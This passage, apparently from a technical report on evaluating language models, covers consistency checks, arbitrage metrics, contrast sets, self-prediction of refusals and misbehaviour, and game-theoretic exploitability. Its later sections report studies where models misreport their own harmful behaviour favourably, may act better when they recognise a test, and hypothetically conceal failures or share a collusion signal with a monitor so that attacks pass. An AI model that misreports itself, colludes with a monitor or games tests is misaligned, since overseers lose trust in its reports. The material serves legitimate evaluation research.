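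This rule is too strong in general, because two statements that contradict each other can both be false. The Meiji era began in 1868, so a model is right to reject both "it began in 1850" and "it began in 1900", yet $\phi$ would record a contradiction. The rule works if one statement is the exact negation of the other or if the model has already accepted one of them. In other cases, the tester can require only that the model not accept both.

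The same function can also compare a model's descriptions of its own behaviour with that behaviour, which is the subject of the next section.

### Running a check

A consistency test has four steps:

1. Choose relations that hold without exception and matter for the model's intended use.
2. Generate sets of linked questions and verify that each set has the intended relation.
3. Put each question to the model separately, several times.
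4. Score every set, and report results for each relation.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated these checks for yes-or-no forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took base questions from prediction markets and news articles and had GPT-4o combine them into sets for ten relations. One relation links the probability of $A$, the probability of $B$ given $A$, and the probability of both. Combining questions at random produces questions nobody would ask, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%, so they had a model rate 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each relation.

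Another model call rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended relation. These sets are easy to get wrong because the exact meaning of a forecasting question often depends on its detailed criteria. One sample question asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. If someone wrote the negation from the title alone, a landing in June 2030 would make the answer to both questions yes. A model that read both carefully could then give probabilities that add up to more than 1 without error.

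The model should see each question in a fresh conversation, since otherwise it can adjust one answer to match another. Repeated sampling separates a contradiction from noise. Suppose the tester asks about $A$ and about not-$A$ $k$ times each, and the answers have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. If the answers vary independently, the sum of the two average probabilities has a standard error of

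$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{k}}.$$

With ten answers to each question and standard deviations of 0.1, the standard error of the sum is about 0.045. A sum of 1.05 could easily be noise, but a sum of 1.4 is almost nine standard errors above 1.

Fluri and colleagues estimated the noise by asking exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. Noise made up a larger share in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.1 with access to news searches as the forecaster. Combining ten runs per question reduced the squared violations among events whose probabilities should add up to 1 by 42%. If the runs vary independently and the combination is a plain average, a tenth of the noise remains, so noise made up about 46% of the original violations. More sampling would not have removed the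 rest. Noise still matters to users, who usually ask only once, so the results should include both the share due to noise and the share that remains without it.

The newer GPT-5.1 forecaster also contradicted itself by a wide margin. On questions released between May and July 2026, its squared negation error averaged 0.047, which is the error when the probabilities for a question and its negation add up to about 1.22 instead of 1. For lists of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, the average was 0.22, as if the probabilities added up to 1.47. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scored many models on similar relations, reports excellent results for most of them. One of its examples is that bitcoin can't be more likely to exceed \$220,000 than to exceed \$200,000. The results may differ because of how the models received the questions. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* the related outcomes belong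 to a single event, so a model probably received them together, while the GPT-5.1 forecaster answered each question separately. If so, the model may be able to follow the rules of probability and still fail to apply them across conversations.

For answers that are labels instead of probabilities, the simplest score is how often the label stays the same when the wording changes. Some agreement occurs by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

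$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, put 600 reasoning problems to eight models in 96 prompt formats each. No change of format had a kappa above 0.75 for any model. Accuracy alone can hide such instability. A model that scores 60% with each of two wordings might answer only 20% of the problems correctly with both. Weber and colleagues also had to check that their models weren't giving the same label to nearly everything, since that would have produced agreement without any understanding of the problems.

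Sometimes the inputs are already related, so the answers can be checked against each other while the model is in use. A car that appears in the first and third frames of a video should also appear in the second, and a camera and a laser scanner on the same vehicle should detect the same objects. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote rules like these in at most 60 lines of code each. Between 88% and 100% of what the rules flagged were real errors. The model was highly confident in some of these errors, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence answers would have missed them.

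### Pricing a contradiction

A plain difference is a poor measure of how badly two probabilities contradict each other. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 are off by 0.1, and so are 0.89 and 0.01. But the second pair implies both an 11% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen, which is a much larger disagreement for anyone who sells insurance against that outcome. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure how much money someone could make from the contradiction.

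They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns $\ln p_1 - \ln p_0$ if the event happens, and $\ln(1-p_1) - \ln(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee in advance:

$$V = \max_{p}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln p_i(\omega) - \ln f_i(\omega)\big].$$

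Here $\omega$ ranges over the logically possible outcomes, $f_i(\omega)$ is the probability the model gave to question $i$'s answer in $\omega$, and $p_i(\omega)$ is the probability the trader gave to that answer. If the model's probabilities are consistent, no trader can guarantee a profit, and $V$ is 0.

Suppose a model gives $A$ a probability of 0.8 and not-$A$ a probability of 0.6. A coherent forecaster gives $A$ some probability $p$ and not-$A$ the remaining $1-p$. If $A$ happens, the model had given the correct answers probabilities of 0.8 and $1-0.6=0.4$, while the coherent forecaster had given them $p$ and $p$. The coherent forecaster's gain over the model is

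$$2\ln p - \ln(0.8\times 0.4) = 2\ln p - \ln 0.32.$$

If $A$ doesn't happen, the model had given the correct answers 0.2 and 0.6, and the gain is

$$2\ln(1-p) - \ln(0.2\times 0.6) = 2\ln(1-p) - \ln 0.12.$$

Raising $p$ increases the gain if $A$ happens and reduces it if $A$ doesn't. The guaranteed gain is the smaller of the two, and it is largest where they are equal:

$$2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.32}{0.12}, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{0.32}{0.12}} \approx 1.633, \qquad p \approx 0.620.$$

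Putting $p$ back into the gain if $A$ happens gives $2\ln 0.620 - \ln 0.32 \approx 0.184$ nats, and the gain if $A$ doesn't happen is the same. Any $p$ between about 0.566 and 0.654 beats the model whichever way things turn out. For a general pair of answers $a$ to $A$ and $b$ to not-$A$, the same steps give

$$V = -2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Big).$$

By this measure, the answers 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010 nats, and the answers 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, almost six times as much. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, exceeded that threshold on more than half of the negation pairs.

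The forecaster who says 0.62 may be wrong about $A$. If the true probability of $A$ is 0.8, the model's answer about $A$ was exactly right and all of the error was in its answer about not-$A$.

Paleka and colleagues then asked whether the consistency metric, which can be computed immediately, predicts accuracy, which can be measured only after the events resolve. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower values are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

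| Relation | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| $A$ or $B$ | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| $B$ given $A$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| $C$ given $A$ and $B$ | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy well, but the simple negation check correlated with accuracy in opposite directions on the two sets of questions. The error rate on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined metric was only a little more informative than the exam. The sample was also small, with only a few language models, tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, and excluding those whose forecasts were worse than guessing. The highest of twenty correlations from so few forecasters is probably partly due to luck.

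A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models also doesn't mean that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several linked questions and answers with the trader's optimal price, which would be 0.62 in the example. This made it more consistent on the relation it had used, but neither its consistency on other relations nor its accuracy reliably improved. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after a small model was trained on forecasting, its arbitrage violations fell by 75% for "$A$ and $B$" and by 67% for pairs in which one event implies the other. Violations for negation rose by 46%, which a single combined score would have hidden.

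### Contrast sets

When the tester does know the correct answers, related questions can still reveal that a model got some of them right for the wrong reason. A contrast set, or bundle, is a group of inputs that differ as little as possible and rest on the same knowledge, but may have different answers. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, give the example of two questions about the plant genera Marsilea and Brabejum, one asking which has more species and the other which has fewer. A model that has merely learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" gets only one of them right if it answers "Marsilea" to both. Contrast consistency is the share of bundles in which every answer is correct:

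$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\big|\{B \in \mathcal{B} : f(x) = y(x)\ \text{for all}\ x \in B\}\big|}{|\mathcal{B}|}.$$

This is stricter than the notion used so far, because a model that swaps the two genera throughout would satisfy any relation between the questions but fail the bundle.

Contrast consistency rises with accuracy, which makes comparisons between models difficult. On 100 pairs of questions, a model with 180 of the 200 answers right must have at least 80 complete pairs, however its errors fall. Johnson and Marasović correct for this with relative consistency. They ask how many complete pairs a model would have if its correct answers were scattered at random over the questions. For $n$ pairs, $a$ correct answers and $c$ complete pairs, the probability is

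$$\Pr(c\mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the $c$ complete pairs, to spread the remaining $a-2c$ correct answers over other pairs so that no pair gets two, and to choose which question in each of those pairs the model got right. The denominator counts all ways to place the correct answers. Relative consistency is the probability of doing no better than the model did:

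$$\mathrm{RC}(c,a) = \sum_{c' \le c} \Pr(c'\mid a).$$

If a model gets six answers correct on a test of five pairs, there are $\binom{10}{6}=210$ ways to place the correct answers. Of these, 80 give one complete pair, 120 give two and 10 give three. A model with two complete pairs has a relative consistency of $200/210 \approx 95\%$. A model with only one has $80/210 \approx 38\%$, the lowest possible score here, so the measure provides little information on very small tests.

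Johnson and Marasović compare two models on 100 pairs of related questions. The first has 130 correct answers and 45 complete pairs, and the second has 150 and 55. The second model has more complete pairs, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, against 93.0% for the first, because scattering the correct answers at random would give it about 56 complete pairs and the first model about 42. The second model is still the better one to use, since it is more accurate. Relative consistency helps researchers find out which training method makes a model treat related questions alike.

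In published results, a grammar parser and a reading-comprehension model completed similar shares of their pairs (17.3% and 17.6%), but the correction shows a large difference between them. The parser got 55.3% of its answers right, which would complete about 31% of pairs by chance, so its relative consistency was close to 0. The reading model got only 40.1% right, but its relative consistency was 97.8%.

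The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is false in practice. If some pairs are easy and others hard, correct answers will cluster in the easy pairs, and a model can score near 100% without any tendency to treat related questions alike. The measure also reaches its maximum too easily on large tests. Three versions of a model, trained in different ways and scored on 844 pairs, all had a relative consistency of 100.0%, although their share of complete pairs ranged from 52.1% to 64.7%.

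### Consistent and wrong

The main objection to checks without known answers is that a model can pass them and still be wrong, most easily by saying nothing of substance. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the negation and paraphrase relations. It satisfies seven of their ten relations and fails the three that involve multiplying probabilities or adding up exclusive events. For example, if $A$ has a probability of 0.5, and $B$ given $A$ also has a probability of 0.5, the probability of both must be 0.25. On the news questions, these three relations had the highest correlations between arbitrage violations and the Brier score. Pres and colleagues raise the same worry about training models to be consistent, since a model could become so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

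A model can also be confidently and repeatedly wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put science and trivia questions to models of up to 72 billion parameters and collected 15 sampled answers to each, in addition to the model's standard answer. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but errors repeated every time were not, and on some questions they were slightly more common. A detector that flags varying answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating the varying errors from correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors.

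The test used models from 2024 and checked only the weakest possible relation, that of a question to itself. A model that gives the same false answer 15 times may still contradict it when answering a different question. But the objection remains, because no number of probability relations can rule out beliefs that are coherent and false. Any probability distribution over possible futures satisfies all ten relations, including one in which the sun will probably not rise tomorrow.

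Removing contradictions can make answers worse. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile the GPT-5.1 forecasts, it removed every violation but worsened the Brier score by 4%. A simple mathematical adjustment also removed every violation and improved the score by 2.8%. The largest improvement, 9.3%, came from a model they had trained for both accuracy and consistency, which left 10% to 18% of the violations in place. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers ways to repair contradictions in simple reasoning tasks, but no effective way to ensure that the repaired answers are also correct.

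The reply to the objection is that consistency limits error from one side only, and that this is still useful. Return to the model that gives $A$ 0.8 and not-$A$ 0.6, and let $q$ be the true probability of $A$. Whatever $q$ is,

$$|0.8 - q| + |0.6 - (1-q)| \;\ge\; |0.8 + 0.6 - 1| = 0.4,$$

so the two answers are wrong by at least 0.2 on average. The arbitrage metric gives a similar bound. The forecaster who says 0.62 beats the model by 0.184 nats in either case, and a forecaster who knew $q$ would on average do at least as well as that one. The model's expected score is therefore at least 0.184 nats worse than the best possible. If the model had answered 0.8 and 0.2, both bounds would be 0, which is compatible with a perfect forecast and with a terrible one.

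A tester can catch some errors that consistency checks miss by using evidence from outside the model. One way is to link an unknown answer to a known one. If $A$ implies $B$ and the probability of $B$ is known to be 0.1, then $A$ can't be more likely than 0.1, so a model that gives $A$ 0.3 is wrong about $A$. A second model can also help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. In Tan and colleagues' study, a larger model from another developer consistently repeated the mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that one model got wrong in the same way every time. Testers also need to measure evasion separately from consistency, for example by reporting the share of refusals or of forecasts near 50%.

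## Comparing what a model says it would do with what it does

To check how well a model predicts its own behaviour, a tester describes a situation, asks the model what it would do, then puts it in that situation in a fresh conversation and compares its answer with what it does. If they differ, the model's self-prediction is wrong, whereas a tester who finds two contradictory forecasts can't tell which one is wrong.

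Testers don't need to ask a model what it would do in a situation they can stage, because running the model gives a better answer. Self-prediction would be useful for situations that are too slow, expensive or dangerous to stage, such as a task that takes an agent several weeks. To find out how far to trust those predictions, testers compare what the model predicts with what it does in situations where they can observe both.

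Pres and colleagues treat this as another use of the consistency function $\phi$ from the previous section. They call it meta-level consistency, because one answer describes the others. Let $D=\{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_K,y_K)\}$ be a set of inputs with the model's outputs, $x_{\text{meta}}$ a question about how the model behaves on such inputs, and $y_{\text{meta}}$ its answer. In the simplest case,

$$\phi(x_{\text{meta}},y_{\text{meta}};D)=\mathbf{1}\big[y_{\text{meta}}\text{ correctly describes }D\big]-1,$$

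which is 0 for a true description and −1 for a false one. Some descriptions contrast two inputs ("I would refuse $x_1$ but not $x_2$"), and a few runs of each are enough to refute them. Others state a property of many outputs, such as an accuracy of about 70% on mathematics questions. For these the tester needs many runs and a score that reflects how far off the stated figure was.

### A worked example

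Suppose a tester has 200 requests that a model should refuse. For each one, the tester asks the model whether it would refuse, then sends the request in a new conversation.

| | Model refused | Model complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted refusal | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Predicted compliance | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Prediction and behaviour agree in 170 cases, or 85%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because the model predicts refusal in 75% of cases and refuses in 70%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree in

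$$0.75\times0.70+0.25\times0.30=0.60$$

of cases. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance from the previous section, is therefore $(0.85-0.60)/(1-0.60)=0.625$.

Kappa treats the 20 wrongly predicted refusals and the 10 wrongly predicted answers alike, and would still be 0.625 if the two numbers were swapped. But the errors have different consequences if a tester only has time to check by hand the 50 requests that the model predicted it would answer. The model does answer 40 of these, which shows the developers a fault they can repair, and the 10 it refuses take up a little of the tester's time. The tester never looks at the 20 requests that the model answered after predicting it would refuse, and each of those answers is harmful. A report should therefore give, alongside kappa, the share of predicted refusals that failed, which is 20 of 150, or 13%. With a sample of this size,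 the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested whether four models could predict their own refusals, using 300 requests that ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. The predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Sonnet 4 predicted refusal and then complied 60 times, and made the opposite error only 3 times. For GPT-5.2 the numbers were 45 and 55. Predicting refusal and then complying is the error that gives a tester false assurance, though Gondil calls Sonnet 4's predictions conservative. His figures imply that Sonnet 4 complied in about a fifth of the cases where it had predicted refusal, and GPT-5.2 in about an eighth, even though Sonnet 4 was more accurate overall. Not all of these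 cases were harmful, since many involved borderline requests that the models nearly always answered.

On requests that a model refused in some wordings but not in others, accuracy was only 56% to 79%. The results also depended on what counted as a refusal. Models often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and Gondil's main analysis counts most such replies as refusals. When he counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%. Testers need to choose a definition beforehand and include it in the question, because otherwise the model may answer using a different one.

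### What a self-prediction has to beat

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, which is the score a tester could get without consulting the model. The simplest baseline is always predicting the most common answer. In the example with 200 requests, always predicting refusal would be right 70% of the time, so the model's 85% is an improvement. In Gondil's test, most requests got an answer, so always predicting compliance would have been right about 74% of the time for Sonnet 4.

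A harder baseline is another model's prediction of the same behaviour. A language model that has read about chatbots can guess that one will refuse to explain how to build a bomb. If a second model predicts the first one's behaviour as well as the first does, the tester gains no accuracy by asking the first model about itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, by drawing on internal states that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Gondil's test doesn't include this comparison, so his high accuracies may reflect general knowledge of what chatbots refuse.

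Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison with models that developers have since replaced. They asked each model to predict a property of its reply to a prompt, such as the reply's second letter or whether it favoured the option that brings in more money, because a model asked to predict the whole reply could simply reply to the prompt. The models could not reason in writing before answering. Without training, they were about as accurate as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. The table shows accuracy on sets of prompts held out from this training.

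| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training data didn't remove it, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's replies, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

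The advantage disappeared in cases that matter more for testing. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up like "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time.

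Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of how it would continue "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then read off the "u". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critique of claims about self-knowledge in models, also discusses this explanation. For a tester, it doesn't matter whether self-simulation counts as introspection, as long as the predictions are right. But the model has to do the whole simulation while computing one short answer, so it can't simulate writing a story or doing a week of work as an agent.

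Song and colleagues make a more damaging criticism. They argue that models predict each other better the more similar they are, and that every model is most similar to itself. According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would produce. They compared models' verdicts on whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's verdicts matched its own probabilities no better than other models' verdicts did, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. If Song and colleagues are right, a tester could use a closely related model's predictions instead of the model's own.

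Two other results support the same conclusion. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a text they had written was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text. In the experiments that *Can LLMs Introspect?* covers, a linear classifier that saw only the embeddings of the input matched the model's own performance. Such a classifier takes little compute to train, so testers can easily add it as a baseline.

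### Knowledge of AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the comparison without training the models first, using behaviour more relevant to safety testing. Their nine tests covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to users. They tested twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

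Each test measures how often the model shows a particular behaviour under many conditions. In the test of giving in to users, the conditions are exam subjects, and the behaviour is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the actual rates, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

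| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |
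| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

Models have difficulty predicting their own behaviour partly because a description leaves out much of the situation. The models' predictions about themselves improved from 0.04 to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. When a model acts as an agent over many steps, even the exact input shows only the start, and what happens next depends on the tools and people it deals with. A tester can find out how much of a mismatch comes from the description by asking the model twice, once with the description and once with the full text of the input. A mismatch can also arise if the model recognises the staged situation as a test and behaves better than it would in use.

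But seeing the questions didn't give the models special knowledge of themselves. Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behavior just as well as asking about itself, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior better than its own answers did. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its own record on other conditions, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for another model that read the same record.

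This would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measured rates. The result is about 0.04 for exam performance, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, but as high as about 0.97 for tests of whether agents break the rules they work under. On those tests there was a lot to know, although some of it may be impossible for any model to report. Answers based on the exact questions did add a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Answers based on a description added nothing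 detectable.

The models also described themselves too favourably. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates from a description that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam performance, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction. In the example with 200 requests, this bias would add to the 20 cases where the model predicted a refusal but complied. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about a generic agent, which removes much of the bias without making the predictions less accurate. They could not fully determine whether the models lacked information about their harmful behaviour or misreported it.

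Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' correlations from descriptions were 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

These findings are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who trained models extensively and then asked about a single short reply, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes something about its reply while answering a question about it, and that training can teach the model to report this, but that no single computation contains a rate. When they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised. But the fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions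 partly described their behaviour before fine-tuning.

### Explanations as predictions

A model's explanation of one decision implies a prediction about others. If a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, it should probably give a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. A tester can change the age in the input and check whether the answer changes.

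Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measure. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a related question. It predicts the tested model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

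$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 30%.

They applied it to 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair came from existing data and differed in at most two features, which kept the altered inputs plausible. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. A score of 100% was impossible because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3 32B, which scored 35.6%, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%.

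However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from having a plausible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence of privileged access. But they excluded models from the same family, which are probably the most similar to the original model, so Song and colleagues' point about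 similarity could also explain the difference.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes of odd behaviour that nobody had chosen in advance. They ran models mostly on real users' messages, then had another model pick out odd behaviour and edit the prompt to find out what the behaviour depended on. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A complete investigation cost about \$1 to \$2.

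Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The training carried over to new cases, including conversations from another source, and the models predicted nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. To test whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour, the researchers trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data about themselves and on data about each other. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The improvement therefore came from the examples, which a developer could also use to train a separate predictor.

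Training models to write open-ended explanations helped weak predictors on new cases but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. An evaluation that used only a weak predictor would have shown an improvement.

### Asking for the situations themselves

In all of these tests, someone other than the tested model supplies the situation. Irving, Bloom and Korbak's *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025) describes the reverse problem of getting the situation from the model itself. Suppose a model behaves well in context A but would insert a security hole into someone's code in a related context B, and that it in some sense knows this, so an honest answer from it would describe B. A solution would be a method that starts from A and produces B even when the model doesn't cooperate.

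The tester can verify a success by running the model on B, without having to trust the method or the model. But a failed search proves little, because the model may be concealing the context, or it may be unable to construct a whole context even though it could tell that one exists. Irving and colleagues think this inability is a small part of the problem in practice.

One proposed application of a method for eliciting bad contexts is testing a model that monitors another model for attacks. The two models might share a signal, perhaps an innocent-looking action, that leads the monitor to let an attack through. The method would find this signal before anyone relied on the monitor.

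Pres and colleagues propose training a model to supply such inputs. Developers give the model a rule, ask for an input that would make it break the rule, and then run the same model on that input. Training rewards the model for inputs that do make it break the rule. But a model that conceals its failures could deliberately write inputs that don't work, so Irving and colleagues expect a solution to need access to the model's internal computations. AISI's agenda lists as an open question whether models contain enough information to construct these inputs. If they do, the agenda suggests, developers could use the inputs to make training data more like what the model will receive in use.

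A search for bad contexts can also succeed too easily by finding jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety training. One commenter on the proposal argues that enough optimisation of the input can make any language model say almost anything. An input found this way shows that an attacker could force the model to misbehave, but not that it would do so in ordinary work. Irving and colleagues believe there is a sensible notion of a bad context that isn't a jailbreak, but they haven't yet defined it. The earlier test of plausibility, whether the tester can say who would send the input and why, excludes strings of meaningless characters but not a well-written deception, since a real attacker might send one.

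## Measuring how much an opponent can gain against the model

A search for bad contexts finds an input that makes the model fail. A tester may also want to know how much the model can lose to an opponent who looks for its weaknesses, and how much effort it takes to find them. The trader who profited from contradictory probabilities was such an opponent, restricted to one type of bet. Game theory defines the loss exactly for games such as poker and Go, where the score determines what counts as losing.

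### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be the first player's average score when the players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, so that the second player's average score is $u_2=-u_1$. A best response to $\sigma_1$ is a strategy that scores the most against it:

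$$b(\sigma_1) = \arg\max_{\sigma_2} u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

A pair $(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if each strategy is a best response to the other, which means that for all $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$

$$u_1(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*) \ge u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*) \quad\text{and}\quad u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*) \ge u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2).$$

In an approximate equilibrium, or $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the second player the same average score $v_2$, the value of the game to that player. The exploitability of $\sigma_1$ is what a best response earns beyond this value:

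$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_1) = \max_{\sigma_2} u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) - v_2 .$$

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), which studies how to profit from weak opponents without taking large risks, defines exploitability this way. Exploitability is 0 for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other.

Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. In equilibrium both players choose each action a third of the time, and the value is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Against a training partner who picks uniformly at random, this player wins, loses and ties equally often and scores 0 on average, exactly as an equilibrium player would. Other opponents do better or worse:

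| Opponent always plays | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|
| Rock | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Paper | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Scissors | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |

The best response is to play paper every time, so the player's exploitability is 0.3. After 1,000 rounds the opponent would be about 300 points ahead. Every strategy scores 0 against a uniform partner, so the average score in training did not reveal this weakness, and training on that score could not have removed it.

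Papers use different conventions to report exploitability for a pair of strategies. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the two players' exploitabilities, whereas *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) takes the larger of the two players' gains from switching. If the rock-heavy player meets a uniform one, the first convention gives 0.15 and the second gives 0.3.

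### What ordinary opponents miss

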